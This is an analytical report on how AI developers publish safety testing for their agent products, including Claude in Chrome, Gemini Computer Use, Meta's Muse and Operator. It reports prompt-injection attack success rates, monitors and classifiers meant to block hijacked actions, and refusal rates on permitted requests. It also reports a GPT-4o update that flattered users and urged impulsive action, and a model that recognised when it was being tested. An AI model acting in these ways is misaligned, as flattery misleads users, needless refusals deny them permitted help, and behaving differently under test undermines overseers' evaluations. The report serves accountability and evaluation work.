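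In December Anthropic connected the extension to Claude Code so that programmers could write code in Claude Code and check the result in the browser. Claude Code could now read error messages and network traffic from web pages, which helps with fixing bugs but also gives text from the web another way to reach an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. The release notes describe the benefit but include no safety results for the two products used together.

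#### General release

With the general release, Claude began to approve its own actions if it judged them safe. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the two protections behind this change. Probes, which are small detectors, scan what Claude reads and warn it about likely attacks. A classifier model then compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks those that do not match. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses the same mechanism for approving actions, so evidence about it in one product is relevant to the other, although the actions it judges are different.

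Anthropic published new test results in the same post. In November 2025, it had reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards. In the new results, 16.7% of newer attacks from professional red-teamers succeeded against the same model with the best safeguards of the time. The two tests differ in more than the attacks, so the gap is only a rough measure of how outdated the earlier result had become. But a product's test results can become too optimistic even when the model and product don't change, because attackers improve.

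The post's first set of results came from tests in Cowork, another Anthropic agent. These tests are relevant to the extension because its side panel now runs as a Cowork session, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. Customers on the Enterprise plan keep the older version until an administrator switches Cowork on, and Anthropic gave no separate results for that version.

### Cowork and Managed Agents

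Cowork brings agents to people who do not program. It has its own page of safety advice, but its test results appear in other documents. The browser test in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card is meant to cover both Claude in Chrome and Cowork, and the launch post for Claude in Chrome contains more results. The card has no section on Cowork, although a browser test covers only part of what an agent with access to a person's files can do.

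Anthropic changed Cowork's memory feature on August 25, 2026, and listed the change in its general release notes. The entry for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came a week later. OpenAI had left memory out of ChatGPT agent at launch because it is a sensitive feature in an agent.

Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers, also changed between model releases. Anthropic's blog lists built-in memory for it in April 2026 and a set of features in May that included coordinating several agents. The Opus 4.8 card came out nine days after the May announcement. Its capabilities chapter has a section that measures how well groups of agents search the web and write programs. Its agentic safety chapter has no section on multi-agent work, even though one hijacked agent might pass bad instructions to the others.

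### Product tests on a model's schedule

The main advantage of Anthropic's practice is that it repeats product tests often. Between May and November 2026, it published agentic safety results for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. A company that uses Claude Code can therefore consult tests of a recent model, whereas a card written for a product's launch describes the model the product used at the time. Anthropic also kept some tests unchanged, such as the Claude Code requests and computer use tasks that the Opus 4.8 card shares with the card before it. When Anthropic changed a test, it usually ran older models on the new version too.

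A single card can also serve releases that differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic can reasonably apply most findings about one to the other, because it has stated how they differ and the difference is narrow, much narrower than the one between a chat window and Cowork.

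The product can affect results even in tests that seem to be purely about the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the card about an exercise in which teams of scientists used Mythos 5.2 on hard biology problems. The teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. As with Operator's trouble reading its screen, a better product could produce a higher score from the same model.

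Anthropic deliberately runs some agentic tests on its models alone, without the products built on them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long contest that paid experts to hijack Claude and competing models. The Claude models had none of the extra protections in Anthropic's products, while the competitors' models ran as customers would get them. Anthropic treats its own results as a lower limit on how well its products resist attack. Tests run both with and without safeguards are more informative about the products, and their results vary by product. For Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, safeguards cut successful browser attacks from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%, but in computer use they made no significant difference against an attacker with 200 tries.

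Information about a single product is harder to gather. For Claude in Chrome, readers need at least two launch posts, a research post, the browser sections of several model cards, the release notes, and the safety pages for both the extension and Cowork. These sources do not always agree. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still cites Opus 4.8, although the general release brought results for newer models, and it gives an attack success rate below 0.08%, compared with 0.5% in that model's card. Both numbers may be right, since the help page refers to a test that combines known attack techniques, while the card refers to attacks that professional red-teamers devised. The help page does not explain the difference, so a user who reads only that page sees just the lower rate.

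The larger gap is in timing, because Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a new model but not when it releases a new feature. Scheduled tasks, the connection between Chrome and Claude Code, and Cowork's memory each changed what an agent could do or how closely a person watched it. Anthropic may have tested all of them internally. Its public release notes describe what each feature does, and a customer deciding whether to turn one on has to judge the added risk largely from that description.

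## What Google DeepMind and Meta have published about their agents

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a card for one model that it trained to operate screens. For Google's other agents, readers have to piece together information from launch posts, security posts, help pages and the cards for general models. Meta has published long reports on the model behind its personal agent, Muse, but apparently no card for the agent itself.

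### Google's card index

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page listed more than 50 cards on November 23, 2026, including some for models that make music or control robots. The table shows what the index lists for each of Google's main agents.

| Agent or feature | Card in the index | What the card covers |
|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner, a browsing agent | None | – |
| Jules, a coding agent | None | – |
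| Agent mode in the Gemini app | None | – |
| Agent features in Chrome | None | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | October 7, 2025 | The specialized model, with safety evaluations from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini Spark, an always-on personal agent | None for Spark; Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 19, 2026 | The underlying model |
| Agents that developers build on Gemini 4 | None for agents; Gemini 4 Argon, October 13, 2026 | The model |

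The index lists models, so Google may have tested a product that does not appear in it. But a customer who wants to know how Jules or Chrome's agent behaves under attack has no card to start from.

### The Gemini 2.5 Computer Use card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Computer Use by further training Gemini 2.5 Pro to control screens, mainly web browsers. The model receives the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions, and replies with one proposed action, such as a click. The developer's software then carries out the action. Google therefore supplied the model that chooses the actions, while developers decided which accounts and permissions the agent would have. Google could not have tested every product that developers would build, but it could have tested the model in a typical set-up.

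Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) gives capability results on two tests of web tasks, Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager, and on one test of phone tasks. Some of the web results came from the tests' official leaderboards. Browserbase, an outside company, produced others with its own harness.

| Test | Google's model | OpenAI's computer-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, leaderboard | 69.0% | 61.3% |
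| Online-Mind2Web, Browserbase | 65.7% | 44.3% |
| WebVoyager, leaderboard | 88.9% | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager, Browserbase | 79.9% | 61.0% |

Google led on WebVoyager by about 2 percentage points on the leaderboard and 19 in Browserbase's harness. Google warned in the card that such results are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions, and described its set-ups in a companion document, *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use* (Google DeepMind, 2025).

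Safety results probably depend on the set-up too, but here Google relied on its evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model before its extra training. The card describes the kinds of testing Google carried out, including attacks by specialist red teams and a review by people outside the development team, but gives no safety figures. It refers readers to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family, for more detail.

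An AI governance expert had anticipated this approach earlier in 2025. After Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", Fortune reported the expert's concern that versions with extra training for a special purpose would no longer get their own evaluation results, even though they can behave very differently from the original. That concern applies to a model trained to click buttons, because a model that reliably refuses to write something harmful may not be as careful about what it clicks.

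#### Risks and protections in the card

Google named three risks. The first was deliberate misuse, which it said included prompt injection from hostile websites. The second was unintentional error, such as filling in the wrong form or taking an action that the user cannot reverse. The third was the release of harmful or sensitive content. OpenAI had described largely the same risks for Operator nine months earlier, and had also measured errors and successful attacks, for which Google's card has no equivalent figures.

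The protections also resemble Operator's. Google trained the model to recognize high-stakes actions, such as purchases, and to ask for confirmation when the developer's instructions call for it. A separate monitoring system stops actions that Google prohibits, requires confirmation for others and blocks sites known to be dangerous. Google's terms also forbid developers from bypassing a required confirmation. This rule works only if developers comply or Google notices when they don't. The card does not report how often the model asks for confirmation when it should.

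Google did not assess the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Its reason was that people could use the model only through the Computer Use tool, which limited it to controlling browsers and phones. OpenAI's results give this reasoning some support, since Operator did worse than the model it came from on several dangerous-capability tasks. But a browser is enough to rent a server or run code, and Google's model was better at web tasks than OpenAI's. OpenAI also reran the two tests it thought Operator's new interface might affect, while Google reported no such reruns.

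Google's launch post, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, calls this document a "System Card", although its title is "Model Card". The document's content is closer to that of a model card, with a good description of the surrounding safeguards. Developers can learn what to protect against from it, but not how well the protections work.

### Computer use in later Gemini models

Google later built computer use into its general models as a tool. It published no updated scores comparing the tool in Gemini 3.5 Flash with the earlier specialized model, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*. Google said it had trained 3.5 Flash to resist prompt injection, but The Next Web found no published research or red-team results to support the claim.

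This change affected the documentation because Google organizes its cards by model. A specialized model gets its own card, even if it has little detail, but a tool inside a general model does not. The index has no computer-use card after October 2025, although the feature has grown. According to Google's developer page *Computer use*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models can operate desktop computers as well as browsers and phones. Google left the 2025 model out of its framework assessment because that model could control only browsers and phones, a reason that would not apply to these newer models.

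The developer page also describes new protections. Developers can adjust the built-in safety policies, override parts of them, and turn on a scan of each screenshot for hidden instructions. Because the scan is optional, two agents built on the same Gemini 4 model may differ in their resistance to hijacking, and a single rate in the model's card could not describe both.

### Mariner, agent mode and Spark

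Google introduced Project Mariner in December 2024 as a research prototype that shopped, searched and filled in forms in the Chrome browser. In the announcement, Google addressed prompt injection by saying it was "working to ensure" that the model learned to put the user's instructions ahead of those from third parties (quoted in Zenity's *A new landing spot for AI agents*). That wording was accurate for a prototype, but it gave readers no measure of progress.

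Google's help page *How to use Project Mariner* describes the agent as available to US subscribers to the company's AI Ultra plan. The agent ran tasks on virtual machines, which are simulated computers separate from the user's own, and showed a live view of its work. An early entry in the AI Agent Index recorded no formal public specification for Mariner and took some details from a demonstration. No safety card or safety report on Mariner was found.

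The Gemini app gained an agent mode in May 2025. For lack of documentation specific to the app, the *Gemini* entry in the AI Agent Index, which is compiled outside Google, relies on the Computer Use card for safeguards and on documents about Gemini 2.5 Pro for risk evaluations. Those evaluations covered weapons, hacking, autonomy and deception, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the framework's thresholds. Google also said that its own teams and outside raters red-team the app itself, but the entry contains no results from that testing.

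Google announced Gemini Spark in May 2026. According to Pulse 2.0's *Google Unveils Gemini 3.5 To Enable Long-Horizon Workflows*, Spark runs continuously on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google gave it to trusted testers before a planned beta for AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* recommends the model for agentic workflows and business processes that last several weeks, but for the model's known limitations, safety policies and evaluation approach, it refers readers to the December 2025 card for Gemini 3 Flash.

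A developer can reasonably reuse a description of its testing methods, but the reference to older limitations is harder to defend because the earlier card came out five months before Spark. Someone deciding whether to give Spark access to their email would learn little from either card about mistakes an agent might make over several weeks. Willison expected people to give Spark a lot of very sensitive data, and thought it could become a leading candidate for the first major agent security disaster.

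### Where Google reports prompt injection

In 2026 VentureBeat found that Google's Gemini 3 documentation still mentioned protections against prompt injection but gave no number, and that the red-teaming in Google's safety framework report did not cover the attack. These findings do not support the same article's claim that Google had moved prompt injection out of its model card and into the separate framework.

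In November 2025, Google DeepMind published its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous capabilities. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and the harmful manipulation of people, with some exploratory work on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). In the cyber section, Google asks whether the model could make serious attacks cheaper for someone who uses it as part of a larger system. As with OpenAI's framework, a model could be harmless by that measure and still be easy to hijack.

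Readers who follow VentureBeat's lead will find useful evidence about misuse, but not how often hijacking succeeds. Before Gemini 4, Google DeepMind listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report on its frontier safety page, although it had updated the framework as recently as April 2026.

Google gives more detail about prompt injection in its security posts. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* covers the Gemini app and Workspace, Google's email and office software. It describes a model trained on examples of attacks, separate models that look for malicious instructions, and protections in the surrounding product, including requests for the user's confirmation. A later post explains how Google keeps looking for new attacks, partly by having specialists simulate them.

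These posts address the products more directly than the model cards do, because they cover software that reads real users' email. They are also easier to update when an attack changes. But customers can't tell from a description of several layers of defense how many attacks get through all of them, and VentureBeat could not find a published attack success rate for any Gemini 3 product.

### Meta's Muse agent

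Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, on September 8, 2026, three weeks before OpenAI launched dots. Muse can send email, book travel, negotiate for its user and keep working after the user closes the app. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), explains the agent's protections at some length and refers readers to two companion posts, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* and *How We Designed Muse*. The launch post has no test results, and we found no separate safety card for the agent.

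The post gives the most detail about connected accounts. Users choose which services Muse can access and what it may do in each, such as reading email but not sending it. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time.

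Muse also runs alongside a second agent, Sentinel, on a dedicated computer in the cloud. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user. An attacker who fools Muse must still get past Sentinel, so the value of this design depends on how often Sentinel detects an attack. OpenAI published a detection rate for the equivalent monitor in Operator, but Meta's launch post gives none for Sentinel.

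Meta keeps passwords and payment details in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. For purchases, a payment service called Link can create a card number that works only once. These measures make it hard for an attacker to steal the credentials, but permissions and confirmations have to prevent a hijacked agent from misusing an account it is already allowed to use. Link also offers free returns on eligible purchases, but these don't help with other mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

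Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests without thinking. Narrow, lasting permissions reduce the number of requests, but they also let more actions go ahead without a fresh decision by the user. To judge whether Meta has found a good balance, outsiders would need to know how often Muse requests approval and how often users catch a bad request.

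### The reports on Muse Spark

Muse runs on Muse Spark, which Meta has documented in much more detail. Meta had already published a full report on Muse Spark in April when VentureBeat wrote in 2026 that Meta had no card for a closed model, meaning one whose weights are not public. VentureBeat pointed instead to LlamaFirewall, a set of protections that Meta offers to developers. On a public test with 97 tasks, LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. Readers can infer little about Muse from that result, because Meta's launch post does not mention LlamaFirewall.

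Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes tests of misuse and prompt injection in which the model acts as an agent. Meta concluded that Muse Spark, like many competing models, was susceptible to prompt injection and to jailbreaks that adapt to its defenses. This is the most relevant warning Meta has published for users of the Muse agent, but Meta published it in a report on the model on April 28, more than four months before the agent's launch.

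Meta wrote that report to justify using Muse Spark in Meta AI, its general assistant. The permissions, Sentinel and round-the-clock operation came later with Muse, so the report can show that the model needs protection but not whether Muse provides enough. The report's favorable results also call for some caution, because Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, found that Muse Spark was more likely to recognize that it was being tested than any model Apollo had examined before.

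Meta's commitments make the same distinction between models and products. When it announced its Safety & Preparedness Reports, Meta said they would contain risk assessments, test results, the reasons for its release decisions and any remaining limitations. It told users of Meta AI that it would evaluate "the models powering their experience" before release. That wording does not clearly commit Meta to publishing a new report for an agent built on one of those models.

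Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark with stronger reasoning and includes only the tests most relevant to that difference. Meta relied on the original protections for the rest and concluded that the risk remained moderate or lower when the model ran in Meta AI. A similarly limited report on Muse could concentrate on hijacking, Sentinel and actions in connected accounts.

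The model has also changed since its first report. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July 2026, again tests agentic misuse and prompt injection. Meta released version 1.3 on September 2 and described its improvements in agentic tasks as significant, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta released the agent six days later, presumably on that version. Anyone who applies the July results to Muse has to assume they still hold after a model update, in new software and with access to a user's accounts.

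## Updates to existing documents when features or models change

A developer that changes a model or adds a feature can retest the affected parts and publish the results as an addendum, so readers don't have to assume the old results still hold. This works only if the developer retests the right things and readers can tell which version of the product the results describe. OpenAI often uses addenda, and its documents from 2025 and 2026 show that both conditions can be hard to meet.

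### Image generation in GPT-4o

In March 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to create images itself, a task ChatGPT had previously passed to a separate model, DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three new sources of risk. Users could upload a picture and ask for changes to it, the results could look like photographs, and the model could follow detailed instructions, including for diagrams and written text. Without protections, someone could have altered a photograph in a way that harmed the person in it, or obtained a diagram for making a weapon.

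The protections worked in sequence. The chat model could refuse a request, filters could block the prompt before the image tool started, and more filters could block the finished image. OpenAI tested them on thousands of conversations from outside red-teamers, thousands more that it generated automatically, and a set of text prompts based on real-world use. It measured how often forbidden content got through and how often the system refused requests that OpenAI's policies allowed.

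| Test prompts | Forbidden output: filters only | Forbidden output: filters and model refusals | Permitted requests refused: filters only | Permitted requests refused: filters and model refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automatically generated | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red-teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals stopped about a third of the forbidden output that the filters missed, but more than doubled the number of permitted requests the system turned down. A test of GPT-4o without the filters could not have measured this trade-off.

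The real-world prompts produced the most forbidden output, although nobody had designed them to defeat the protections. OpenAI did not publish how many prompts there were or how many asked for something harmful, so the 6.8% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The prompts were also text only, so they did not cover changes to uploaded photographs.

OpenAI barred users from editing realistic uploaded pictures of children and built a classifier to recognize such pictures. In a test on almost 4,000 images, the classifier identified 97% of the realistic pictures of children. It recognized only 77.6% of the realistic pictures of adults as showing adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

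OpenAI loosened some rules and tightened others. It had tried to stop DALL·E from depicting any public figure, but it let GPT-4o depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It also began refusing requests to imitate the style of a living artist. OpenAI described several of these decisions as applying "at launch", so the addendum is a poor guide to what the feature allows now.

When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it carried over the model's existing ratings for dangerous capabilities, stating in a footnote that the launch had not triggered further evaluations under its safety framework. That is mostly reasonable, since the ability to generate images does not add to a model's knowledge of subjects such as biology. But a diagram can be easier to follow than a paragraph, and OpenAI had listed weapons diagrams among the new risks. Its evidence on images with instructions for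 illicit activities came from only 25 red-teaming prompts and 309 generated prompts, compared with 1,266 and 1,627 for violent, abusive or hateful images.

### Addenda as a routine form

ConductAtlas's copy of OpenAI's safety page from August 2026 linked to 14 documents, eight of which were addenda or updates to earlier cards. Some of these added to documents that were already updates. For example, the document for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex was an addendum to the GPT-5.2 card, which was an update to the GPT-5 card.

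The safety page also linked to a separate site where OpenAI publishes its newer documents. In late November 2026, the eight most recent documents on that site included addenda or updates for GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-Rosalind-6, a life-sciences model. The other four were cards for an image generator, a voice model, a cybersecurity model and a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material.

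A document can depend on earlier ones without being called an addendum. OpenAI's April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes protections with the same foundations as those of Images 1.5. The new version could also search the web while planning a picture, which the older protections had not had to cover. The later card for Images 2.5 describes new risks by comparison with Images 2.0, mainly that more realistic pictures could make more convincing deepfakes.

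Safety documentation for specialized models also inherits results from the parent model. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an earlier model in the life-sciences series, by training GPT-5.5 further, and offered it only to approved organizations. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) leaves out results for abilities other than biology because they were comparable to GPT-5.5's. This is a good use of inheritance because OpenAI named the parent model, explained where the new one differed, and tested that difference.

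The word "addendum" gives little idea of how much a developer retested. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, actions in agentic settings, mental health, factual errors, and whether the model respects warnings and blocked commands. It needed to be close to a full card because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* promotes the model for operating computers and reports that it matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token.

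Voice is a harder case because two models share the work. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the voice model passes it to what OpenAI calls "our latest frontier model", which was GPT-5.5 at launch, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.6 the next day, so "latest" could soon have meant a different model. Outside developers can also connect the voice model to GPT-6 Astra or to another company's model. A card for the voice model can cover how it speaks and what it refuses, but the answers to harder questions depend on a second model that may change.

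### Operator's move to a new model

On May 23, 2025, OpenAI switched Operator, its browsing agent, from GPT-4o to o3. The version of Operator offered to outside developers through an application programming interface (API) stayed on GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) compared the new version of the product with the old one in an addendum to its system card for o3 and o4-mini.

| Test | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 |
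|---|---|---|
| Resists known jailbreaks | 37% | 97% |
| Refuses illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Wrongly refuses harmless tasks | 30% | 13% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 92% | 94% |
| Successful prompt injections (model alone) | 23% | 20% |
| Protects "restricted" personal data | Not tested | 100% |
| Protects "semi-restricted" personal data | Not comparable | 92% |

By far the largest improvement was in resistance to jailbreaks. This helped Operator's users but not developers on the API, whose model had not changed. OpenAI gave no separate score for the API version, but a developer who read only the o3 column would have judged that version far too favorably.

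The apparent improvement in prompt injection is much weaker evidence. OpenAI reran the original card's 31-scenario test, so the drop from 23% to 20% is a difference of about one scenario. OpenAI did not change the second model, which monitors the screen for attacks, and published no new detection rates for it. Leaving them out is defensible because the monitor examines screenshots, but a different underlying model may visit different pages and so produce different screenshots.

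The last two rows of the table have no old scores for comparison. OpenAI had changed its definitions of personal data after the first Operator launched, and it created the "restricted" test even later. By May its testing software had changed so much that OpenAI could no longer run the new tests on the GPT-4o version. On semi-restricted data, o3 scored 100% outside Operator and 92% inside it, one of the few places where the product did clearly worse than its parent model. Readers can't tell whether the old Operator had the same weakness. The missing scores concerned a model that developers were still building on at the time.

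A developer can avoid this problem by keeping its tests compatible with every version that customers still use. If that takes too much work, it can run both the old and new tests on the new model, so that at least one set of results can be compared across the two versions.

OpenAI's update also omits one of the original card's most informative tests, a count of Operator's mistakes on 100 ordinary tasks. The 94% confirmation rate doesn't show whether the new model made fewer errors or different ones. OpenAI checked by hand for leaks of private data in nine scenarios and judged the remaining risk to be low.

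The new Operator inherited o3's dangerous-capability ratings, which were all below High. OpenAI confirmed that Operator did worse than o3 on biology tests, and noted that it had little extra training and no direct access to a terminal. This argument for reusing the ratings is sound as long as the product has fewer tools than the model had when OpenAI tested it. ChatGPT agent, released two months later, had a terminal, so OpenAI could not have used the same argument for it.

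### Two versions of GPT-5.6 with the same names

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI introduced new versions of two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, in ChatGPT. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which documents the update, adds the month to each name to distinguish the versions.

| Product on August 6, 2026 | Model version | Document with its test results |
|---|---|---|
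| ChatGPT, Free and Go plans | New default, apparently GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | August 6 update |
| ChatGPT, Plus and Pro plans | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | August 6 update |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (July) | July 9 system card |
| ChatGPT Work | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (July) | July 9 system card |

A third document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), came out on June 26, when the company gave the models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Within six weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol had three official safety documents, only one of which reported tests of the version then in ChatGPT.

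The documents cover different risks as well as different versions. The July card includes tests of whether the models overwrite a user's files and whether they ask for confirmation while operating a computer, both important for an agent. The August update has neither test and concentrates on conversation, adding tests of how the models treat teenagers. That suited a ChatGPT release, but if OpenAI had later moved Codex to the August models, the update would have been a poor basis for judging them there.

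OpenAI mostly compared the August models with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. Sol did worse on gore and sexual content, and OpenAI relied on an extra filter to keep graphic sexual material from users. Sol also did worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations, although OpenAI did not see this decline when it tried the model with real users. The company promised to look into why the results differed.

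OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. But the same update gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to raise Sol's reasoning effort, so the results are less certain for people who turn it up. OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum effort, to find the most the models could do.

For dangerous capabilities OpenAI reran some tests and skipped others:

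- It reran the biology tests related to the High threshold, and both models again qualified as High.
- It skipped one of three tests for the Critical level in biology. The models had to pass two of the three to count as Critical, and had already fallen short on the other two.
- It ran the cybersecurity tests on nearly finished versions of the models, and said it had added no new hacking-related training afterward.
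- It did not run the tests of AI self-improvement, because the August version of Sol performed much like the July one on several general tests of ability.

The first two decisions follow clearly from the framework's rules. The other two depend on a judgment that the versions are similar, which outsiders have little evidence to check. The two versions of Sol had similar results where OpenAI compared them directly. On requests involving severe biological risks, the July version responded safely 94.3% of the time and the August version 95.4%.

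The table above soon went out of date. By late October, OpenAI was offering GPT-6.1 Terra in both Codex and ChatGPT Work.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a small but damaging update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without a system card or addendum. The updated model flattered users, a tendency called sycophancy, and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

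OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the likely cause. The company had combined several changes, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. This is a problem for any system of addenda, because a developer that tests each change separately can miss their combined effect.

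The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and trusted the users' reactions over its testers' impressions. By Sunday, April 27, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

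At that time OpenAI published system cards only for "big new launches". It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mainly to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI expected this change to be subtle and did not actively announce it, and its release notes gave too little detail about what was different. A system card would not have reported the flattery, because nobody had measured it, but a short public note about the new training signal could have helped outsiders recognize the problem and its likely cause sooner.

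OpenAI's first explanation was brief, and Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, recalled having criticized it as "relatively thin". Willison welcomed the second one and compared it to a good report on a service outage. In it, OpenAI undertook to do several things differently:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions
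- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI wrote that it had learned there was no such thing as a "small" launch, but its new commitments did not include a system card for every update.

Six months later, OpenAI did publish an addendum for an update to ChatGPT's default model, but more than three weeks after the update was deployed. On October 3, 2025, the company deployed a version of GPT-5 that it had trained to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Until then, the available system card described the earlier version.

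### Matching a document to a running product

To apply a safety document to a product, a reader needs to know which version of the model the developer tested and when. A family name such as GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't identify the version if two versions share it, and neither does a date alone, since the two versions of Operator were available on the same day.

The reader also needs to know which tools the model had during the tests and which safeguards were on. Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. In ChatGPT, OpenAI put the rules for when GPT-5.6 asks for confirmation in the model's instructions, partly so that it could change them quickly. Outside developers can write their own rules. A test of confirmations therefore shows how the model behaves under one set of instructions, and another product may use the same model with a different set.

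OpenAI had also relied on extra cautionary instructions to stop earlier models from overwriting users' work, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid the problem without them. Anyone comparing the models' scores needs to know that the older models had these instructions.

Even a correctly labeled score can refer to a later version of a model than the reader expects. OpenAI notes in its recent cards that its scores for older models may come from newer versions of those models. The overview of the GPT-6 Astra card compares Astra with "GPT-5.6 Sol" without specifying the July or August version. Readers can find an older model's launch results in that model's own card.

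A change log, a dated list of revisions, helps with some of this. The log at the top of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has six entries from September 2026. Besides the caution about alignment tests and the appendix on dots, it records these changes:

- On September 9, OpenAI rewrote a section about models that think about how testers will grade them, and removed a chart that it thought was confusing.
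- On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly.
- On the same day, it added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- Also on September 22, it noted that it had updated some alignment tests. The main text keeps the results from the old tests, and the appendix gives Astra's results on the new ones.

Because the log records the correction to the health scores, anyone who had cited those scores in the first 19 days could learn that they were wrong, although the entry does not give the old values. OpenAI sometimes also marks revisions in the text. The July card for GPT-5.6 has a passage on automated prompt injection tests labeled "Added August 3, 2026".

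These logs record changes to the documents. They show when OpenAI corrected a score, but not necessarily when it adjusted a filter, rewrote a product's instructions or connected a new tool. Anthropic's release notes for Claude in Chrome are closer to a log of the product, but they don't include safety results. A combination of the two would be more useful to customers, with each product change linked to the latest test that covers it.

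Google DeepMind dates its model cards, and Meta numbers the versions of Muse Spark, which helps readers match a document to a model. But readers can't tell from a date or version number alone which optional safeguards a finished agent uses, such as Google's scan for hidden instructions.

Old documents must also be easy to find for as long as people use the versions they describe. By September 5, 2026, OpenAI had put the four oldest documents on its safety page behind a "Load more" button, according to ConductAtlas. They included the addenda for GPT-4o's image generation and for Operator on o3.

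## Surveys of what agent developers disclose

Surveys that cover more developers than just OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta show how often developers publish safety information about an agent itself, not just the model inside it. The most detailed is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which a team led by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge published in February 2026 and revised in May.

### How the 2025 Index works

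Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates, which they found mainly by asking AI research tools, and applied three sets of criteria:

- **Agency:** The product had to work with limited supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls, make changes on a computer, and handle varied tasks.
- **Impact:** It needed one of three things: high public interest (10,000 web searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of leading AI companies.
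- **Practicality:** Members of the public had to be able to use it for general purposes without programming skills.

The last rule excluded specialized coding agents such as GitHub Copilot. Claude Code qualified because it can do general work by writing code. Thirty products remained: 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents, and 13 enterprise agents, which businesses use to automate work such as updating sales records. These rules favor large companies, so the results may not hold for small developers.

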